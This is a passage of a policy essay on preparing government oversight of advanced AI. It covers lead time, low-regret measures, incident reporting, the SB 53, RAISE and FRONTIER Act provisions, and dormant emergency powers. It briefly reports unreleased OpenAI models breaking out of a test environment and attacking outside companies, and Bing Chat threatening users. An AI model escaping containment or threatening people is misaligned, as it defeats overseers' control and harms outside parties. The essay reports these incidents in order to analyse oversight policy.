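- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

The fourth assumption matters most for timing. Deep uncertainty alone would be a reason to wait, as it is for the company with the factory. But a government without testers, information or legal powers does not really have the option of regulating well next year, so by waiting it loses the choice it meant to keep open.

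Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, quotes their essay approvingly and expects good AI policy to come from many corrections over time. But he does not want this to excuse timidity. He says that if evidence starts arriving quickly, governments should be ready within a couple of years to adopt measures that would seem radical today.

Bullock (2026) thinks the strategy should appeal to anyone who sees even a small chance of transformative AI. Its broad appeal may come partly from postponing the hardest question, which is when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock accept that this moment may come, but they do not say what evidence would show that it had.

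### What capacity building costs companies

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best evidence is the lapsed Biden-era reporting rule, which involved only an occasional email from each of about five companies. None of the companies objected to the basic idea during the public consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed that the government must keep them secure.

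In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar claim and distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Process rules are usually much cheaper to follow. If a government requires companies to register large AI systems and sets the size threshold slightly wrong, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take even the more demanding steps, such as risk assessments.

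This is reasonable evidence about a few very large companies, but neither work includes measured compliance costs. The email is cheap only because the company has already paid for the safety tests it reports. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits cost more than reports, that public disclosure can expose trade secrets, and that careless rules on reporting or whistleblowers could do real damage.

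The burden also depends on how many companies the law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its advanced R1 system, released a few months after the veto. They conclude that an agency should be able to update such definitions. But an agency that lowers the cost threshold to catch cheap, capable models will also bring in smaller companies without compliance departments. The claim that the burden is negligible is believable for reports from five very large companies today, but much less certain for fifty firms in 2030.

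### How much public money it justifies

Winter and Bullock also think that keeping these options open is worth "almost unlimited" public money, and as much effort and political capital as it takes. They say that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over.

How much a government should spend on a project that will probably fail depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of working, and that if it works it lowers the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected value is 0.05 × 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $500 million. A government should pay $50 million for it but not $1 billion, and the expected return would be a thousand times the cost only if the project cost $500,000 or less. A larger disaster would raise these figures, but they would still be finite, and each further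 project would probably achieve less than the one before.

Money also cannot buy everything the strategy needs. In the worked comparison, preparation is worth at most 30 units a year, because it cannot remove the last year of lead time. If a slow parliament causes that delay, a larger testing laboratory will not shorten it. Bullock mentions pay offers from Meta so large that governments are unlikely to match them, and recommends hiring reforms as well as bigger budgets. Political capital is scarcer still, since a minister who uses it on AI has less left for hospitals or housing.

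Governments spend so little now, however, that they could justify multiplying their budgets several times without the extreme "almost unlimited" claim. Watney estimates that a fully capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would cost about $84 million a year, or roughly 25 cents per American. He blames the failure to fund it largely on inertia and low political interest. According to Winter and Bullock, Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much as CAISI receives.

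### Whether capacity invites overuse

Libertarians worry that a government able to regulate AI will do so too early. Bullock compares this to giving officials a hammer and hoping they will not imagine nails. He concedes he cannot rule this out, and relies on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

In the worked comparison, the strength of the objection depends heavily on the forecast. At a yearly chance of 10 per cent with no warning, preparation saves 30 units. Enacting the reform at once would avoid 40 units of loss but impose 50, for a net loss of 10. Preparation is therefore worthwhile on average unless it tempts the government into early enactment more than 75 per cent of the time. At a yearly chance of 3 per cent, preparation saves only 9 units and early enactment loses 38, so the threshold falls to about 19 per cent. People who expect dangerous AI to arrive late therefore have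 good reason to take the objection seriously, and a promise of oversight may not satisfy them.

A later government could also abuse powers that this one builds up with good intentions. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Yet a president might need those powers in a real emergency. Testing laboratories and reporting duties are safer to build because they are harder to use against political opponents.

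### Strict rules now

Some people think capacity building is far too little. They want the law to ban development of the most advanced AI, or to license only companies that first prove their systems are safe. Many of them appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which in its strictest form forbids any activity that might endanger the public until someone has shown it to be harmless.

The usual argument for strict precaution is that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Infinite losses are then possible whether AI is restricted or developed, so the argument can't decide between the two. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make the world safer if authoritarian states continued the research. As a rule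 of thumb, they prefer to assume that new technologies usually bring a net benefit in the long run. But past benefits are a weak guide to rare disasters, because a ruinous invention could still follow many useful ones.

Strict rules can be justified even if the possible losses are finite. They are the better choice if the harm would be sudden and irreversible, even a prepared government would have too little warning to respond, and legislators already know which rule would work. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Licensing medicines works because regulators can run trials that show whether a drug is reasonably safe, but Watney's example suggests that AI researchers are still changing their minds about basic precautions.

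Winter and Bullock argue that supporters of strict rules should back capacity building anyway, since a ban has no realistic chance of passing soon in America or Europe and a future regulator would need the staff and information. This is sensible, but Watney expects important AI laws to pass in brief bursts after a shock, as American security laws did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If parliament used such a moment only to fund another testing body, supporters of strict rules might wait a long time for another chance.

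### Relying on existing law and waiting for evidence

Adam Thierer and other libertarian writers favour *permissionless innovation*. As Winter and Bullock describe it, government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, and companies would not need approval to do something new. In the worked comparison, this is the best policy if warning time is at least four years, because even an unprepared government could act in time. It is also right if the threshold is very unlikely, or if courts can repair the harm. But METR's report on Anthropic, discussed in the previous section, gave governments at most about thirteen months' warning if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

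Winter and Bullock think that most people who hold this view doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Few people would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without restriction, and a transformative AI might have comparable military uses. They also warn companies that an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and incompetently when the public finally demands action.

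A milder position is to wait for evidence. The venture capitalist Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, would keep existing rules until researchers understand how the risks of AI differ from those of other computer systems. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science.

Casper and colleagues think that demands for evidence can become a way to delay, though they do not object to evidence itself. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used such demands this way for decades. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Making similar demands does not show that today's sceptics are insincere or mistaken, since a self-interested person can ask for evidence that really is missing.

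Their stronger argument is that the missing evidence will not appear on its own. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an explanation. Companies have little reason to document dangers when those documents could later be used against them in court. Disasters can also follow a long period of reassuring results. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Casper and colleagues conclude that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing limits on what companies do, but is a reason to move quickly on rules that make them disclose what they know.

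This answer fits option theory, in which waiting has value only if information is coming. It may also satisfy more of the sceptics than the heated debate suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers that Casper and colleagues criticise, recommends a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, which would hardly include a reporting duty.

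Waiting for evidence also delays action by the time it takes to legislate. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, warned during the debate over SB 1047 that if governments waited for AI to show a dangerous ability and then spent 24 months on legislation, they might be too late. It suggested asking people who want more evidence what evidence would persuade them to act, as a fair test of their sincerity.

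### Making society more resilient

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject putting a probability on dangers from AGI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. They oppose costly commitments based on such estimates and favour *resilience*, which means strengthening society's defences so that attacks and accidents do less damage. Watney borrows a comparison from the scientist Michael Nielsen, who observes that people became safer from fire mainly through building codes, alarms, insurance and fire brigades, and much less through safer matches.

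Resilience lowers the yearly harm in the worked comparison, so it helps even if the threshold comes without warning. If better defences for the power grid cut that harm from 100 units to 50, an unprepared government's expected loss falls from 40 to 20. These defences also work against human hackers, whatever happens with AI. However, utilities may need years to replace old equipment, and defences that limit the damage from a cyberattack may do nothing about other dangers, such as a loss of control over AI systems. Resilience therefore mostly adds to preparation rather than replacing it.

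Their objection to probabilities is fair, but a government can often decide without a precise estimate. In the worked comparison, it only needs to judge that the yearly chance is above 1.7 per cent to justify preparation. Someone who finds "10 per cent" meaningless may still be willing to say whether the chance is above or below 1.7 per cent.

### Slowing development to gain time

All these policies take the pace of AI as given. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, questioned that assumption in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others.

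A slowdown gives governments more time, but it does not by itself make them readier. In the worked comparison, an unprepared government loses 400 units when the threshold is crossed without warning. If a slowdown cuts the yearly chance of crossing from 10 to 5 per cent, the average wait grows from ten years to twenty, but the eventual loss is still 400. It falls to 100 only if the government uses some of the extra time to prepare. Advocates of a slowdown therefore need to say what governments would do with the time and how long that would take.

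A pause just before the threshold could be much more efficient than a general slowdown. A government that needs four years to prepare but gets one year's warning would need a three-year pause, whereas a government that had already prepared would need none. Preparation therefore reduces the need for a long pause, which should interest people who think the drawbacks of pauses are too great.

Slowing AI could have large drawbacks, because each year of delay postpones new medicines and other benefits, and a pause in one country may let another take the lead. Winter and Bullock's doubt about authoritarian states fully applies here, since a rival that does not pause may cross the threshold anyway. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose 1955 essay gave Watney his title, thought bans on dangerous technologies would fail because their useful and harmful uses were too hard to separate. The advantage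 of slowing AI now is that only a few companies would have to agree.

Companies could not simply agree to pause AI development, even if they all wanted to. Watney warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could prevent voluntary coordination on safety, and Winter and Bullock want the US government to state which kinds of safety information companies may share. An agreement to slow down would probably need clearer legal protection than such a statement would provide, and a way to check that every company was complying. A government that might want a pause in 2028 has to start work on both well before then.

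## Incremental measures worth taking whatever the date

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing *automated AI research*, in which AI systems develop further AI systems with little human involvement. A month later, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They propose 23 measures they think the government should take even if such research never becomes dangerous, and give five criteria for choosing such low-regret measures.

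### Five criteria and two measures

The report's example of a bad measure is a ban on new data centres, which Fist and colleagues fear politicians might rush to adopt if AI research went wrong and the public demanded action. The table applies their criteria to that ban and to a duty to report serious AI incidents to the government.

| A low-regret measure should | Duty to report serious incidents | Ban on new data centres |
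|---|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Yes, if the law defines incidents narrowly | No, it also stops harmless computing |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Yes, companies can go on selling their products | No, existing AI needs data centres too |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely | Yes, the reports also help against ordinary hacking | No, the country loses investment and services |
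| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Yes, careless companies have to report too | No, a country with a ban falls behind the others |
| Avoid creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its power | Mostly, since officials only receive information | Doubtful, since companies that already own data centres gain power |

Someone who thinks the threshold is very close and every alternative is too slow might still want the ban, but that choice depends on being right about when the threshold will arrive.

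Of the five criteria, only the one about cost restates the usual meaning of "low-regret". The other four exclude measures with bad side effects. None of the five concerns time, so a measure could meet them all and still take ten years to put in place. Planners therefore have to consider lead time separately.

The 23 recommendations cover transparency, government expertise, guidelines for managing risk, verification technology, resilience to cyber and biological attacks, the American lead over China, and diplomacy. Some of them also depend on beliefs that not everyone shares. To extend the American lead, Fist and colleagues would tighten export controls on chips and chip-making machines, expand the electricity supply and make data centres easier to build. They argue that a longer lead would give the US more time to manage the dangers. The lead would help if American companies used it to slow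 down when necessary, but if they used it to go faster, the new data centres would bring the threshold closer, and people who fear it would regret the measure.

### A plan to pace automated AI research

In the Institute for Progress's description of pacing, officials would first set thresholds by working out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power out of the risky research. The company could use those resources to sell and apply existing AI, or to study how to make further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, but the aim is to prevent daily jumps as large as Claude Mythos Preview's in hacking.

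Fist and colleagues want the government to prepare for this but not to do it yet. The testing body CAISI would write guidelines that set the thresholds, specify how much human oversight the research needs, and explain how to move researchers and computing power without ruining the companies. The hardest parts of the plan are therefore still unwritten. A company would need a very large incentive to leave its most valuable research while its rivals carried on. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. But guidelines take few resources to write, and without them a government would have to invent its thresholds during an emergency.

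### What each measure makes possible later

Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, thinks the 23 recommendations would give countries, especially the US, more options. Whether a measure adds options is a useful way to judge incremental measures, because most of them do little to prevent harm by themselves.

Reporting duties help a government decide when to start larger reforms. Fist and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much of their research AI does, how often people check its work, and how far their unreleased models are ahead of their released ones. Regular figures from every company could reveal an acceleration like Anthropic's months sooner than METR's report did. But Fist and colleagues oppose a legal duty to publish these figures. They would legally require only information about risk management, incidents and the principles that companies train their models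 to follow, along with protection for whistleblowers. The voluntary figures would give the most warning, and a company has the most reason to withhold them when it is pulling ahead. A duty to report them confidentially to the government would be a reasonable compromise.

Whistleblower protection gives officials a way to learn that a company's safety assessment is false, which they will need if a later licence depends on such assessments. California's law, described below, forbids AI companies to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on older state law.

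Government testing helps officials prepare to decide whether companies should need approval before they release a model. CAISI has agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered a compulsory review, but its executive order in June made the scheme voluntary. Officials can still learn from voluntary testing which tests work, how long they take and how often the results change a company's plans. But a company can withdraw just when it expects a bad result. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, mentioned in a Fortune opinion article (2026), would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing.

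Testing requires technical staff, so hiring has to start before any of this becomes compulsory. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have at least 184 staff, some of them working inside AI companies. It considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and would give CAISI direct access to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. Without that access, a tester might see a threshold approaching and be unable to tell anyone who could act on it.

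Secure information sharing would let rival companies respond to a threat together. Senators Schiff and Banks have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill (published on GovInfo) on collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks". The amendment includes a definition of antitrust law, presumably because companies that share such information want protection from that law. Fist and colleagues also propose common guidelines for protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Without good security, a slowdown might only give a foreign government time to steal the most advanced model and continue developing it.

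Research on verification could make an international agreement possible. Fist and colleagues think the US could enforce limits at home with the threat of legal action, but that rival countries would need a way to check each other's compliance. They propose a consortium of government and industry, hardware for testing the methods, prizes, and eventually a data centre built so that outsiders can verify how its owner uses it. This work is one of the best candidates for an early start because the technology has to be developed before a crisis, and only the research money would be lost if no country ever wanted an agreement.

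### What legislatures have enacted

American state legislatures have mostly passed disclosure laws and dropped stricter proposals. CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds four duties in all of them: to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan does.

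Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

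Under SB 53, a company that breaks the promises in its published framework can face a fine. This suits a field where expert advice keeps changing, because the legislature did not have to decide which precautions work. But the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still goes further than California's law in some ways. Companies must report incidents sooner, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial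 Services will administer the Act. Large developers will pay for that office, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS reports that, unlike the earlier California and New York laws, it requires developers to have an outside party evaluate their models. Legislators had put similar requirements into both earlier bills and then removed them.

The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models cover more companies and more kinds of harm. All developers of such models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models. These duties began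 to apply in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later.

### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it in committee in September. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes duties that increase with a company's size. For instance, a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would need a yearly compliance audit.

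| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Optional |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Yearly audit for large developers, and continuous assessment for the largest |

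The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power that is hardly incremental. The Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. Much of the incremental part of the bill could pass without this power, but the sponsors have tied the two together.

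Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models, and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

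### Start dates that slip

A law may not take effect until years after it is passed. The EU's AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The EU's Digital Omnibus then moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Companies that had bet on a delay were better off than those that had prepared on time, which had spent the money up to sixteen months early.

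Colorado's AI Act of 2024 fared worse. It covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, but no court had ruled when Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement is based on notices to the public, and the privacy group EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The delay gave opponents more time to change the law before anyone benefited from it.

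One remedy is to start a duty when the standards and other support it depends on are ready. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025. Duties for high-risk AI systems would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The final law keeps only the fixed dates. This gives companies more certainty, but if the standards are late again, the EU will again have to choose between an unworkable rule and another delay.

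A start date tied to readiness has the opposite weakness, because it may leave no one obliged to do the preparation. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the legislature has no deadline for deciding. When a start date depends on finished standards, companies that would rather not comply may also have little reason to help finish them.

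Whether a duty starts on a fixed date or when certain conditions are met should depend on what it requires. Companies can report incidents and publish safety frameworks with the staff they have, so these duties should start on a fixed date. Compulsory testing requires tests that work, so a government could name an official to decide when they are ready, give that official a deadline, and set a latest start date. The FRONTIER Act does part of this by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

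### Whether small steps replace large ones

Supporters of fundamental reform worry that a weak law can be worse than none. Politicians may feel they have dealt with AI and move on. Companies and officials who have adapted to the first version may defend it against a better one. People may also believe the law protects them from dangers it doesn't cover.

There is good evidence for the last of these worries. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The threshold for other harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Californians who had heard about "mandatory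 incident reporting" would probably have expected it to cover them. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists loss of control without mentioning injury, so that bill might close the gap.

There is less evidence that small laws use up political attention. California passed SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, and Illinois added compulsory outside evaluation within another year. The FRONTIER Act followed with audits and emergency powers. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, as Lau and colleagues report. That interest could still produce a badly designed ban, and modest bills can also fail. A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

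The American laws give some support to the worry that a first version limits later ones. New York weakened the RAISE Act to match California's law, and the text published by the New York State Senate repeats part of California's statement of purpose almost word for word. A federal law can set such a limit for the whole country. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, said of such a provision, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Industry groups reply that differing state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. A federal minimum that lets states go further would leave some of that expense in place but allow states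 to improve on the rules.

The political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that many small changes can transform an institution without any single major reform. One way is *layering*, in which legislators add a new rule beside the old ones and the new rule gradually takes over. Another is *drift*, in which a rule stays the same while circumstances change, so its effect changes.

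Bruno Palier's chapter in their book gives an example of layering. In 1991, France introduced a tax of 1.1 per cent on almost all income to help pay for social security, which until then had relied mainly on contributions from wages. Governments of the left and right raised the tax in steps to 7.5 per cent by 1998, when it replaced most of employees' health insurance contributions.

Jacob Hacker's *The Divided Welfare State* (2002) describes an early measure that hindered later reform. The US exempted employer-provided health insurance from income tax, and the private system grew until insurers, companies and many insured workers could lose from a national one. Hacker sees this as an important reason why the US never adopted national health insurance, and President Clinton's attempt at broad reform failed in 1994.

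In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen expect that when opponents can easily block new laws, the result will be layering if officials have little freedom in how they apply existing rules, and drift if officials have a lot. Bills are easy to block in Congress, and a law that lets companies write their own safety frameworks leaves a great deal open to interpretation. On this theory, the likely danger for SB 53 and similar laws is drift, in which the statute stays the same while the models it covers become far more capable.

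This research is mainly case studies, often chosen because something interesting happened, so we can't tell from it how often small steps succeed. Small steps also take a long time to develop. Seven years is quick for a change in the tax base, but a law passed in 2027 that took that long would mature in 2034, too late under all but the slower AI forecasts.

The French tax was easy to strengthen because a later government only had to raise a rate. An AI law can also be easy to strengthen if it lets a regulator tighten the minimum contents of a safety framework without returning to the legislature. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow this. But it would also let the regulator raise the size thresholds, which would exempt more companies, and its summary mentions no power to lower them.

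## Preparing fundamental reform before it is needed

Politicians and researchers have proposed fundamental reforms for advanced AI, including licences for AI development, a federal AI department, an international agency or joint project, and new taxes and benefits for an economy with less paid work. Some of these proposals are already bills.

### Licences and a federal department

Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, comes close to a licensing regime. A company could not deploy an advanced system until it had met requirements such as giving the government detailed information about the system's training and design. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, S. 2938 covers systems trained with more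 than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but only Congress could approve it, so the law might be slow to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. A bill in the New York State Legislature also provides for licence fees for advanced AI systems.

Representatives Trahan and Obernolte propose licensing the inspectors instead. Their June draft includes a category of "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their later FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce license such organisations to assess AI companies. The government would then need fewer testers of its own, but still enough to recognise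 a bad inspector.

Proposals for a federal AI body have become more ambitious. A bill in the previous Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have placed that office in the Department of Commerce. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar now want a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, are both in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

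The bill would permanently ban *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in most areas or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also need to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

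The pause would deal with lead time by barring American companies from developing more advanced systems until the regulator is ready. That might take years, because Congress can refuse to fund a department and the Senate can refuse to confirm its leaders. For example, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

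The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it to include AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September the AI had to exceed people across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Existing models arguably met the first definition, so it might have banned products already on sale. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people. Current chatbots can write a convincing lie, so regulators would have to decide what level of this ability to ban.

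The think tank ITIF (2026) called the ban "a profound mistake", arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Some critics in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would begin before any other country had accepted one. Casar replies that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind.

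The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican Congress. The Democratic victory in November improves its chances somewhat, but the sponsors must reintroduce the bill in January, and Landes doubts that every Democrat would support 20-year prison sentences. President Trump could also veto it. Even if the bill fails, it may be the most readily available draft after a disaster, so its wording matters now.

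### Drafted laws and dormant powers

Suppose a licensing regime takes four years to set up, with one year for drafting, one for passing the law, and two for hiring staff and developing tests. A finished draft saves the first year, and a testing unit already at work saves the last two. The year in parliament remains. Preparation could not remove this delay in the earlier worked comparison either, because only a power that is already law can do so.

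Britain has tried the first method. After Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal of an influenza pandemic, officials concluded that they would need new legal powers and drafted a pandemic influenza bill. That draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, which was introduced on 19 March and became law six days later. Among other things, the Act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly and courts hold more hearings by video. Officials could hardly have written such a long and varied law from scratch in the weeks available. However, the House of Commons had only one day to examine it, so a government with a draft in reserve should publish it and invite criticism before the law is needed.

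Germany's constitution has allowed dormant laws since 1968. Some of the government's powers to direct workers and supplies can apply only after the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has declared a "state of tension" or specifically approved their use. Declaring a state of tension takes two thirds of the votes cast. The Bundestag never declared one in the fifty years after 1968.

Congress could pass an AI licensing law on the same model, with one vote to enact it and a later vote to activate it. Legislators could then debate definitions and appeals before an emergency, and decide within a few days of one whether to activate the law. The first vote would be the harder one to win, because companies would oppose a dormant law almost as strongly as an active one, and libertarians would suspect that somebody would soon find a reason to activate it.

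A legal power also needs a practical means of using it. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would achieve little if the company could not shut its system down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, which WLRN also describes, would require companies to maintain ways to do that. Passing this requirement first would be sensible, since engineers may need months to build and test the controls.

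### Interim international agreements

International reform has an especially long lead time because every government can hold out for better terms. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a US agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a joint project in which several countries would develop advanced AI together. Their model, described in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), is the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.

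INTELSAT began in August 1964 with an interim agreement among a group of mostly Western countries. The American company Comsat managed the system and initially held about 61 per cent of the votes. Other countries disliked this but had little satellite technology of their own. The agreement provided for a conference in 1969 to negotiate permanent terms. The first satellite was in orbit by April 1965, long before the members had settled who should run the organisation.

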